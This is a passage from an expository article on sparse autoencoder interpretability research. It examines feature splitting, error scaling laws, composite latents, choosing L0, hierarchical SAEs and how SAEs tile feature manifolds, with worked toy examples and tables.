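*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) concludes on theoretical grounds that, for one kind of dictionary, splitting continues forever as the dictionary grows.

The argument depends only on the loss function. Suppose that, after we subtract the constant vector c, an activation vector is (3, 4), and that the dictionary rebuilds it from two latents at right angles with strengths 3 and 4. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the total strength, 3 + 4 = 7. Now add a latent that points in the direction of (3, 4). It can rebuild the vector on its own with a strength equal to the vector's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The total strength falls from 7 to 5, which lowers the penalty, and the error stays the same. The same is true of any activation vector that needs two latents with different directions, so if latents are plentiful, the best dictionary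 has a latent for every activation vector in the data.

Gao and colleagues' example of a useless infinite dictionary is therefore close to what the standard loss rewards. Shi and colleagues give a small example of the same problem, a dataset on which 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieve a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents.

Dorrell also works out when splitting stops sooner. Activation vectors that lie on the same straight line outwards from c can share a latent, because they differ only in strength, and vectors very close to c need no latent at all. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a flat cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm. So the count can level off under this loss, but at a number that depends on the sparsity penalty and on how the data line up. Activation vectors from real text are unlikely to line up this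 way, so the number of latents would probably keep growing with the amount of text.

This result applies to an ideal dictionary, for which a perfect procedure chooses the strengths. A real SAE has a simple encoder that cannot always pick the best latent, and nobody trains one with as many latents as there are tokens in the data. Still, the result means that levelling off would not by itself prove that the latents are the network's features, because the count could also level off once the dictionary had memorised all the data.

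### The error curve

The reconstruction error gives a simpler test, because it needs no rule for matching latents. If a dictionary had found everything, enlarging it further should not reduce the error. Leask and colleagues report these values for their eight GPT-2 dictionaries:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Error | Fall from the previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
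| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

The first few drops in error are partly due to the rising L0, since more active latents make reconstruction easier. From 6,144 latents upwards, the L0 stays near 43, so the comparison is fairer. The error is still falling at the largest size, although each doubling reduces it by less than at the start.

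The percentages may shrink because the larger dictionaries needed more training, rather than because the count is approaching a limit. All eight dictionaries were trained on the same 300 million tokens. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 Small, the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the dictionary size to the power 0.6. At that rate, the largest of these dictionaries would need about 18 times as many tokens as the smallest.

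Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the error for different dictionary sizes N and numbers of active latents. With 50 latents active, it comes to about

error = 1.68 × N^(−0.18) + 0.19

where an error of 1 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation vector. The part that depends on N is a power law, so every doubling of the dictionary shrinks it by the same proportion, here about 12%. Halving it takes about 46 times as many latents. The constant 0.19 is a floor, the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress.

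That formula describes one layer of GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with up to about a million latents each. The error fell at very different rates in different layers, and more slowly where the activation vectors lay on more strongly curved surfaces. This suggests another reason for a floor, since a sum of a few straight directions cannot follow a curved surface exactly.

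Only six of the layers had enough dictionary sizes for Zaher and colleagues to estimate a floor, and in those layers the choice of formula mattered a lot. In three layers of the smaller model, the exponent was between 0.12 and 0.23 without a floor, and between 0.38 and 0.40 with one. The same measurements can describe either slow improvement that never ends or faster improvement towards a limit. The formula with a floor fitted better in most cases, but the evidence is weakest at the largest sizes, where it matters most. The largest SAEs were the furthest from finishing training, and they produced most of the measurements that the researchers discarded for not fitting the expected shape. The researchers leave open whether the floor would remain in an infinitely large dictionary.

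No one dictionary size has proved the most useful, either. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single latent could answer each of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is in a particular language, and larger dictionaries generally did better. Leask and colleagues ran a similar test on eight datasets and found that the effect of size depended on the task. When they tested removing concepts from a model, larger dictionaries tended to do worse. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

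### Why a smooth curve settles so little

A power law has the same shape between a thousand and ten thousand latents as between a million and ten million, so the curve has no natural stopping point. A finite list of features can produce the same curve, so this doesn't show that the supply of features is endless.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show how a dictionary's error can fall as a power law in its number of latents, N. Suppose that every feature is either present or absent, that some are much more common than others, and that one latent is enough to capture each. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most common features, and the remaining error comes from the rarer ones. If the frequency of features falls as a power law with rank, the error falls as a power law in N.

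We can use this model to see how a finite total would change the error. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−1.5). With N latents, the remaining error is proportional to 1/√N if the list of features never ends, and to 1/√N − 1/√M if it ends after M features. Suppose M is a billion, roughly the total that Olah's argument about San Francisco suggested. The error would then be only about 3% lower than for an endless list at a million latents, and 50% lower at 250 million. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million.

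A finite total would also be hard to detect because it only subtracts a constant, 1/√M, from the formula. The formulas that researchers fit already include an adjustable constant, the floor, whose value nobody knows in advance. Until the dictionary reached the full billion, a finite list with a high floor would give exactly the same curve as an endless list with a lower one. In this model, the flattening in the GPT-2 table doesn't suggest that features are running out, because without a floor, a finite list makes the curve steeper as the dictionary nears the size of the full list.

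The number of features found can also grow more slowly than the number of latents. Some features may be continuous, and an SAE can keep lowering its error by spreading more latents over one of them. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the most common feature was continuous and all the others were either present or absent. Out of 100 million latents, the dictionary used about 97 million on the continuous feature and found only 3 million features in all, though its error still fell smoothly as the dictionary grew.

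Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on how quickly features become rarer, going from the most common to the rarest, and on the shapes of the continuous features. Michaud and colleagues say that neither is known. Measuring how often latents activate would give an estimate of how quickly features become rarer only if each latent corresponds to one feature.

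## How do sparsity and nested concepts decide what counts as one feature?

A latent for blue squares might correspond to one feature, or to two features, blue and square, that occurred together. Reconstruction error can't distinguish these cases, because a dictionary can rebuild the same activation vectors exactly with or without a latent for blue squares. Which dictionary an SAE learns depends on how strongly its training rewards sparsity and how many latents it has.

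### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues illustrate the choice with a network that represents coloured shapes. Every input has one colour (red, green or blue) and one shape (circle, square or triangle). Suppose that each of these six properties has its own direction of length 1, that all six directions are at right angles to each other, and that each activation vector is the sum of the input's colour direction and its shape direction.

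A dictionary with one latent per property has six latents. It rebuilds the vector for a blue square by activating "blue" and "square" with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine latents and activates only "blue square". That latent needs a strength of about 1.41, because the vector blue + square has a length of √(1² + 1²) = √2. Both dictionaries have zero error, but the sparsity penalty is about 29% lower with nine latents, so the standard loss is lower too.

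An ordinary encoder can compute these composite latents. If d is the direction of the "blue square" latent, the rule

f = ReLU(2(d · x) − √2)

gives √2 for a blue square and zero for the other eight combinations. A blue triangle, for instance, has d · x = 1/√2, which makes the sum in the brackets exactly zero.

The gap between the two counts grows quickly. With m attributes that have v values each, one latent per value makes m × v latents, and one latent per combination makes v^m. For three attributes with ten values each, there is also a middle course, which combines two of the attributes and leaves the third separate:

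| Coding | Latents | L0 | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Two attributes combined, the third separate | 110 | 2 | 2.41 |
| One latent per combination | 1,000 | 1 | 1.73 |

All three dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, so we could report 30, 110 or 1,000 features for the same layer. The dictionary with 1,000 features has the lowest penalty.

Composites are not always better, however. Six composites would leave three of the nine coloured shapes without a latent, so an SAE with only six latents does better with the separate properties. Nine composites are also enough only if the strengths of colour and shape keep a fixed ratio. If colour is sometimes twice as strong as shape, the vector for a blue square points in a different direction, and rebuilding it exactly with a single latent takes another composite. Finally, the composites' advantage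 in the table comes from a penalty on total strength. An SAE that instead keeps the two strongest latents already achieves zero error with six latents, so nine cannot improve on that. If it keeps only one latent, it needs at least nine to achieve zero error.

Peng and colleagues use an analogy to explain the pressure towards separate latents. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree" to save a word each time. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second invented word, "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk. If trees and sidewalks often occur apart, "tree" and "sidewalk" work better in a small vocabulary.

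### Two readings of a split latent

Given these examples, feature splitting can be read in two ways. Bricken and colleagues read the narrow latents of a large dictionary as closer to the network's true features. The other reading is that the network has a modest number of separate features, and that the narrow latents are composites produced by the sparsity penalty. If a large dictionary had 1,000 latents for our three attributes, the network would have about 1,000 features on the first reading and 30 on the second.

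In their dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for the word "the" in texts about topology and abstract algebra, and another for "the" in texts about complex analysis. The network may have a separate feature for each, or it may have one feature for the word and one for each topic, in which case both latents are composites of a word feature and a topic feature. With 50 common words and 100 topics, the second arrangement needs only 150 features, but these could form 5,000 composites.

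The directions of the latents aren't enough to tell whether they are composites or true features. Two composites that share one component, such as "the" + topology and "the" + analysis, have a cosine similarity of ½ if the components are equally strong and at right angles. So composites form clusters of similar directions, as closely related true features would.

Composites can also distort counts of new directions. A composite of three equally strong features has a similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, to each of them. This is below the threshold of about 0.7 that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2, so it would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary already had all three parts.

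The second reading also implies that composites can take the place of rare real features, as critics of SAEs pointed out in 2024. Suppose that a network has three features, A, B and C, that A and B often occur together, and that our SAE has three latents. The SAE could learn all three features, or it could learn A, B and the composite A + B and leave out C.

Suppose every feature has a strength of 1 when present, and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. On an input with both A and B, the composite lowers the penalty from 0.2 to 0.141, which reduces the loss by 0.059. On an input with C alone, leaving C out raises the error from 0 to 1 and lowers the penalty by 0.1, which increases the loss by 0.9. The dictionary without C therefore has the lower loss if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C occurs alone. Differences of that size are common in language, where some words and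 topics are thousands of times more frequent than others.

So even an SAE with exactly as many latents as the network has features may learn the wrong ones. If we add a fourth latent, the SAE may use it for a mixture of A and B in different proportions instead of for C.

Experiments soon confirmed that SAEs can learn composites. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites toy models from 2024 in which SAEs merged features that the experimenters had defined as separate. The simplest of these experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, because every input contained one of two "x" features and one of two "y" features, always at equal strength. The data therefore contained only four directions, one for each combination. An SAE that learned those four described the data correctly, and nothing in the data favored the experimenters'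 list of features over the SAE's. Later versions are better evidence because most inputs contained only one feature. In those, SAEs found the separate features more often, but still not reliably.

### A two-valued property with ten latents

Splitting in a real model can be harder to interpret than either reading suggests. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found the ten or more latents mentioned earlier for the order of two names in GPT-2 Small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

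For comparison, they built a dictionary by hand from three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and the order of the two. For every value of each attribute, they averaged the activation vectors of the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave one direction per name in each role and two directions for order. Three active directions were enough to approximate an activation vector well. To make the model behave as if the order had been different, they only had to remove one direction and add another. Such edits produced the intended prediction more than 80% of the time. Edits using SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences required more changes, and edits using SAEs trained on general text often required 32 or more to have a measurable effect.

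Two directions for order were therefore enough to control the model, yet the SAEs used ten or more. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this. When Makelov and colleagues retrained the SAEs with different random starts and different data, the latents for order were more alike than chance would predict. The researchers also caution that splitting order into many latents isn't necessarily a failure, because the sparsest description of the model's internal states may not include a two-valued property that people find natural. But the latents had no clear meaning, so they don't look like composites of familiar concepts.

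The same experiments showed that an SAE can find fewer features for one property when the features for another are stronger. In one part of the model, the repeated and non-repeated names both affected the output, but the SAEs learned many latents for individual non-repeated names and few for repeated ones. The features for the non-repeated names were slightly stronger, and when the researchers weakened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names.

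### Is there a correct L0?

The right amount of sparsity might prevent these composites. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present on an input. Most researchers had treated L0 as a free choice between sparser and more accurate dictionaries.

Their smallest test had five features at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of two were present at once. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started a second SAE from this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount of its direction. By the same logic,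 a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature if the two rarely occur together.

A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Training moved the SAE away from the true features because that lowered the error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens whenever L0 is below its true value, since some small change to the correct dictionary will then lower the error. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned some mixtures, but many of its latents were still correct.

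In a real model, nobody knows how many features are present on an input. The researchers propose finding the correct L0 from the latents. They train SAEs with different values of L0 and calculate the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents in each one. Latents that contain parts of the same features resemble one another, so mixing raises the average. In the toy models, this average was lowest at the true L0.

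In experiments on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents per dictionary, the average similarity rose sharply in both models when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 of around 200 also did best on more than 100 tasks that tested whether a few latents could detect a given property. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. If this result is right, their latents are probably mixtures, so counting them would not give the number of individual features.

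The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding an exact one. In one layer of Gemma, the average similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0. In another, it was lowest at an L0 near 200 for one type of SAE and between 250 and 300 for another type. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed, so a single L0 may be too high for some latents and too low for others.

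The method also depends on the researchers' assumption that a network's features are nearly at right angles. For the coloured shapes, the six separate latents are all at right angles, so their average similarity is 0. Among the nine composites, half of the 36 pairs share a colour or a shape and have a similarity of ½, so the average is 0.25. The measure therefore favours the six latents over the nine, which is the answer we want if the assumption holds. But if some real features are close together, a dictionary that kept them apart might be wrong.

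Later work supports the warning about low L0 more clearly than the idea of a single correct L0. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial data with 16,384 known features, of which 34 are present on average. When they used each latent to detect the feature it resembled most, changing L0 traded false alarms against missed cases. The best L0 may therefore depend on which mistake matters more.

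*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same data to compare SAEs with 20 active latents and with 100. It measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| SAE design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

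In every design, 100 active latents gave better matches than 20, although 100 is about three times the true value of 34. This fits the finding that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high. We can't tell whether 34 would have been best, because the comparison included no values between 20 and 100. Peng and colleagues likewise found in simulations that the number of active latents has to be roughly right but not exact.

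Even a precise value of L0 would not determine the total number of features, because a dictionary with an L0 of 200 could have 30,000 latents or 30 million.

### Where to cut a tree

Colours and shapes are independent of each other, so they at least have a natural list of six parts. Nested concepts have no such list, because every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal. We can count the narrowest concepts, the broadest ones or all of them.

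Suppose that every concept in a tree divides into b narrower ones and that this happens h times. The tree then has b^h concepts at the bottom, its leaves, and a total of

1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

concepts at all levels. The *SynthSAEBench* data contain 128 trees in which b is 4 and h is 3, so each tree has 64 leaves and 85 concepts in all. The number of features in these trees depends on where we cut them:

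| What we count | Features in the 128 trees |
|---|---|
| Top level only | 128 |
| Second level only | 512 |
| Third level only | 2,048 |
| Leaves only | 8,192 |
| All levels | 10,880 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count the concepts at every level of their trees as features. The other 5,504 of their 16,384 features lie outside the trees. They can be confident in this count because they gave each concept its own direction when they made the data.

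If every concept above the leaves divides into at least two, including the upper levels of the tree less than doubles the count. The depth of the cut matters far more, and here it changes the count by a factor of 64. For a real network, the count therefore depends more on how fine the network's finest distinctions are than on whether we add "dog" to a complete list of breeds.

### Pets, dogs and cats

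A tree with one broad concept and two narrower ones shows how the broad concept can be missing from a dictionary. The example uses three perpendicular unit vectors: one for being a pet, one for what is specific to dogs, and one for what is specific to cats. A dog's vector is pet + dog, and a cat's is pet + cat. Half of the inputs are dogs and half are cats.

An SAE with one latent does best by reconstructing every animal as the average of a dog and a cat, pet + ½dog + ½cat. For a dog, this leaves out half of the dog direction and adds half of the cat direction, so the squared error is (½)² + (½)² = ½. The error for a cat is the same. The latent is active on all dogs and cats, so a researcher would call it "pet".

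With two latents, the SAE can have one along pet + dog and one along pet + cat. The error then falls to zero with only one latent active at a time. Keeping a latent for "pet" and adding one for the dog direction would be worse, because cats would still have an error of 1.

With three latents, the SAE could finally have one for each direction. But that doesn't lower the error, which is already zero, and it raises the penalty:

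| Latents | Average error | L0 | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pet | 0.5 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Pet; dog direction | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Whole dog; whole cat | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Pet; dog direction; cat direction | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The SAE therefore stops using a separate latent for the parent as soon as it has one for each child, even if a third latent is available. The same holds for a parent with any number of children, as long as exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. With n kinds of pet, n latents for whole animals are enough, while a separate parent latent brings the total to n + 1 and raises L0.

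A dictionary can keep a latent for a parent concept if some of the concept's cases have no latent of their own. For example, if it has latents for dogs and cats but none for ferrets or tortoises, a "pet" latent helps to reconstruct the activations for ferrets and tortoises. It also helps when a text mentions a pet without saying what kind. The activation vector is then just the pet direction, which the latents for whole dogs and whole cats can reconstruct only with an error of ⅓. In both cases, the "pet" latent may be active only on inputs that the more specific latents don't cover, so a researcher who looked at its strongest examples might not recognise it as "pet".

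### Do hierarchical dictionaries find the levels?

Several newer kinds of SAE are designed to keep parent concepts. Bussmann and colleagues introduced one called the Matryoshka SAE, which puts its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation vector several times, first using a few latents from the start of the list, then progressively more, and finally all of them. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions. Because the first latents have to reconstruct the vector without the later ones, training favours general concepts at the start of the list.

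We can apply this to the pets, using an SAE with three latents, of which at most two can be active at once. Suppose the SAE must reconstruct the vectors first with only the first latent and then with all three available. If the first latent is the average pet, the first reconstruction has an error of ½. The other two latents can add the difference between a dog or a cat and the average, which brings the second error to zero. If the first latent is the whole dog instead, the first reconstruction has an average error of ¾. So a dictionary that keeps the parent, the average pet, has the lowest loss.

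If the first attempt uses two latents instead of one, it rebuilds everything exactly with the whole dog and the whole cat, and the parent disappears again. The researcher's choice of lengths therefore decides whether the dictionary contains "pet", even though the data and the total number of latents are the same.

Even when the parent feature survives, the SAE learns the direction of the average pet, not the pet direction we started with. If the data contains only dogs and cats, nothing in it distinguishes these two directions as candidates for "pet".

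Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on an artificial tree of features. It recovered the features almost perfectly, including the parents, while a standard SAE had parent latents that were inactive when their children were present. This shows that the design can recover levels that exist. But the SAE had as many latents as there were features, and the training steered its L0 towards the true value. Researchers don't know the number of features or the true L0 for a real network.

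For Gemma 2 2B, the team trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with earlier stretches of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on cases that a narrower latent covers. At an L0 of 40, its rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 in a comparable standard SAE. The number of latents needed to detect a word's first letter fell from three per letter to one, or from about 78 to about 26 for the whole alphabet, although the dictionaries were the same size and trained on the same activations. Reconstruction was slightly worse, accounting for 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

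Tests on data with known features disagree about how well Matryoshka SAEs recover those features. In *SynthSAEBench*, they matched the true features best of all the designs, despite poor reconstructions, but in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* they matched worst on the same benchmark. The two teams used different training settings and different measures of a match, so at least one of those choices affects the ranking. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

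Matryoshka SAEs put broad latents first but don't record which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. In *Tree SAE* (2026), Cao, Nhat and colleagues build these links into the dictionary. Each latent below the top level can have a parent, in which case it can be active only when the parent is active. During training, the method periodically moves inactive latents to parents that are active often or that leave a large error.

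Activity alone is poor evidence that one concept is nested inside another. In a GPT-2 dictionary, one latent responded mainly to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", and whenever it was active, the time latent was weakly active too. The usual test treats one latent as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is, so it would classify politics as a kind of time. By the same test, a latent that was active on 20% of all tokens, with no meaning that anyone could identify, counted as the parent of almost any other latent.

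Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition: both the parent's and the child's directions must help rebuild the child concept. Their SAE had more pairs that met both conditions than the other designs did. Some of its pairs still failed, and it had many dead latents, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure.

The researcher also chooses the number of levels in a Tree SAE. Cao and colleagues trained versions with two and four levels, and both did well at avoiding splitting, so these results give little reason to prefer one depth. The hierarchical SAE in *Digging Deeper* (2026) is more rigid, with exactly two levels and a dictionary of the same size below every top-level latent. With K latents at the top and S below each, it has K + K × S latents, regardless of how many natural subdivisions each concept has.

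Concepts may not form a tree, because one concept can belong under several others. "Tennis racket", for example, belongs under both "tennis" and "racket". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a concept to have several parents. In SAEs trained on visual data, it found that the latents were a reasonable basis for hierarchies but the relations between them were often faulty. For example, a parent latent tended to weaken as its child strengthened, even though strong evidence for a tennis racket should also be strong evidence for tennis.

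Some evidence suggests that language models have their own hierarchy of concepts, which a better method could find. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could read parent–child relations from the activation vectors of four models, in five subject areas. Changing the vectors along the directions these methods found changed the models' next-token predictions. "Animal" may therefore be something a model represents and uses, not just a name researchers give to a group of narrower latents. That would be a reason to count the upper levels as well as the leaves. We still wouldn't know how many levels lie between "animal" and "spaniel", or how far below "spaniel" the model's distinctions go.

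## How many features is a continuous quantity?

Dividing "spaniel" into narrower categories may eventually end, if only at the individual dog. A quantity such as temperature can be divided forever, because there is always another value between any two. For example, 20.5° lies between 20° and 21°, and 20.25° lies between 20° and 20.5°. If a language model has a different activation vector for every temperature, counting each temperature as a feature gives infinitely many features. We would need a reason to count them all as a single feature instead.

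### Days on a circle

A feature manifold is a curve or surface on which a network represents a continuous quantity, with nearby points standing for nearby values. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the standard examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions into clusters, rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster at a time, and looked at the results in the few dimensions where they varied most. In GPT-2, one cluster put the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also intervened on the circles in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

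In the Anthropic update that contained the San Francisco estimate, Chris Olah argued that the linear representation hypothesis can accommodate such circles. He kept the ideas that features add together and that a stronger feature has a longer vector, but dropped the idea that every feature has a single direction. Each point on a manifold then lies on its own ray from zero, and moving outwards along that ray increases the intensity without changing the value. A ray behaves like an ordinary feature direction. But nothing distinguishes one ray from the others, so if rays count as features, one manifold contains infinitely many.

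Models also use manifolds for quantities they have to compute. In text with a fixed line width, a writer has to start a new line before the next word runs over the edge, which is hard for a model that receives tokens rather than individual characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. They found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running character count as a position on a curved manifold with few dimensions. Families of sparse latents tile this manifold, meaning that each latent covers a stretch of it, much as a "place cell" in an animal's brain is active in one part of a room.

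### How many latents cover a circle?

The number of tiles depends on how much error we allow. Take a circle of radius 1, with its points spread evenly, and a dictionary of n evenly spaced latents of which only one may be active at a time. If a point is at an angle φ from the nearest latent, the best strength for that latent is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ, or about φ² when the angle is small. Each latent covers angles up to π/n on either side. The average of φ² over that range is

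error ≈ π²/(3n²)

so the number of latents grows as we ask for more accuracy:

| Mean squared error allowed | Latents needed, one active at a time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 19 |
| 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.0001 | 182 |

If two latents may be active at once, four are enough for zero error. They point right, up, left and down, and any point on the circle is a weighted sum of two neighbours. Three latents, 120° apart, would be enough if the encoder could choose the best pair for each point, but an SAE's simple ReLU encoder can't compute the right strengths for two of them while keeping the third off.

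Tiles may give a lower loss than the exact solution, even when a dictionary can represent both. With four latents, the average total strength is 4/π, or about 1.27, while a single tile needs a strength of about 1. With λ at 0.1, the average loss is 0.127 for the four latents and about 0.109 for 19 tiles, because tiling reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The same tradeoff produced the "blue square" latent. Michaud and colleagues saw it when they trained small SAEs on points from a circle. As they added latents, the SAEs divided the circle into smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

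Manifolds with more dimensions need more tiles. Suppose that a manifold has d independent ways to vary, and that each latent covers a patch of width r. The number of patches is then proportional to (1/r)^d and the error to r², so

n ∝ error^(−d/2)

To cut the error to a tenth, a curve needs about three times as many latents, a surface ten times as many, and a six-dimensional manifold a thousand times as many. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish the number of ways a manifold can vary from the number of dimensions of the space it needs. A circle varies in one way and needs two dimensions. The version of a torus (the surface of a doughnut) that they use varies in two ways and needs four dimensions. The number of latents needed for tiling depends on how many ways the manifold can vary, while the number needed to rebuild the whole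 manifold exactly from a fixed group depends on the dimensions of the space.

Coastlines raise a similar problem. Measuring a rugged coast with a shorter ruler gives a greater length, because the shorter ruler follows bays that the longer one skipped, and the measurements may never converge. But the rate at which the length grows can be a stable property of the coast. Similarly, the number of tiles on a manifold has no final value, but its growth rate is well defined and can be used to find d. The statement "19 latents at an error of 0.01, one active at a time" is also definite, and is the kind that Shi and colleagues ask for.

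The count would stop growing if the network used only certain isolated points on the curve. For example, seven such points need seven latents at any tolerance fine enough to tell them apart. One of the tests described later checks for this plateau.

### Tiles or new features?

A dictionary of fixed size must divide its latents between features, so each extra latent used to tile a common manifold leaves one fewer for rarer features. To work out the best division, Michaud and colleagues adapted Ari Brill's model of how neural networks allocate capacity.

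They assume that every activation vector is a sum of features, that each feature has its own subspace at right angles to the others, and that each latent serves only one feature. The assumptions are false in detail, since real features overlap and composites serve several at once, but they let us split the loss into one term per feature:

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on the feature when it is present. The nᵢ must add up to the dictionary size N. With features that are simply present or absent, this gives the earlier result that the dictionary finds the N most common ones.

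When a feature is a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the feature gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues assume two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so features quickly become rare when α is large. The loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β), so a small β means the loss falls slowly as latents are added.

In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so one more latent must save the same amount wherever it goes. One more latent on feature i saves an amount proportional to pᵢ × nᵢ^(−(1+β)). Setting this equal for all features gives

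nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Now let D be the number of features that the dictionary finds. The rarest of them gets about one latent, so nᵢ is about (D/i)^γ, and adding up all the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ × (1 + 2^(−γ) + 3^(−γ) + … + D^(−γ))

The result depends on whether β is smaller or larger than α:

- If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the sum in the brackets approaches a constant. So N grows as D^γ, which means that D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)).
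- If β is above α, then γ is below 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). The powers of D combine to give N ∝ D, so the number of features found keeps pace with the number of latents.

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary 100 times larger multiplies the number of features found by only about 25. The number of features found per latent falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In the other case, this ratio approaches a constant, which need not be 1.

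We can't tell from the error curve which case we are in, because the loss falls as a smooth power law in both, as N^(−β) in the first and as N^(−α) in the second.

A single manifold can cause this problem. In the earlier simulation, with α at 0.5, 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the rest tiled the manifold. The dictionary divides its latents so that one more tile would lower the loss about as much as one more feature. If β is 0.05 and frequencies are measured relative to the manifold's, the 97-millionth tile lowers the loss by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly as much as a latent for the three-millionth most common feature would. If those 3 million features are the ones worth counting, the dictionary's size overstates their number by a factor of more than thirty.

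### Do real dictionaries fill up with tiles?

The answer depends on α and β. The tile calculation gives a first guess at β. If the error falls as n^(−2/d), then β is 2/d, which is 2 for a circle and 1 for a surface. With α at 0.5, only manifolds with more than four dimensions would use up the latents, so those for days, colours and character counts would not.

Michaud and colleagues measured β by training SAEs on artificial spheres. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling as the number of latents grew to 10,000. β was roughly 0.05, much lower than 2/d, probably because their loss includes the sparsity penalty, most of which remains however fine the tiles are.

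Michaud and colleagues got a different result when they varied the points' distance from the centre of each sphere between 0.5 and 2. The loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension of the space, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. For a circle, this is the exact solution with four latents. Olah's rays suggest that real manifolds also vary in distance from zero, which represents intensity, and Engels and colleagues saw such variation in their data. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause trouble in practice.

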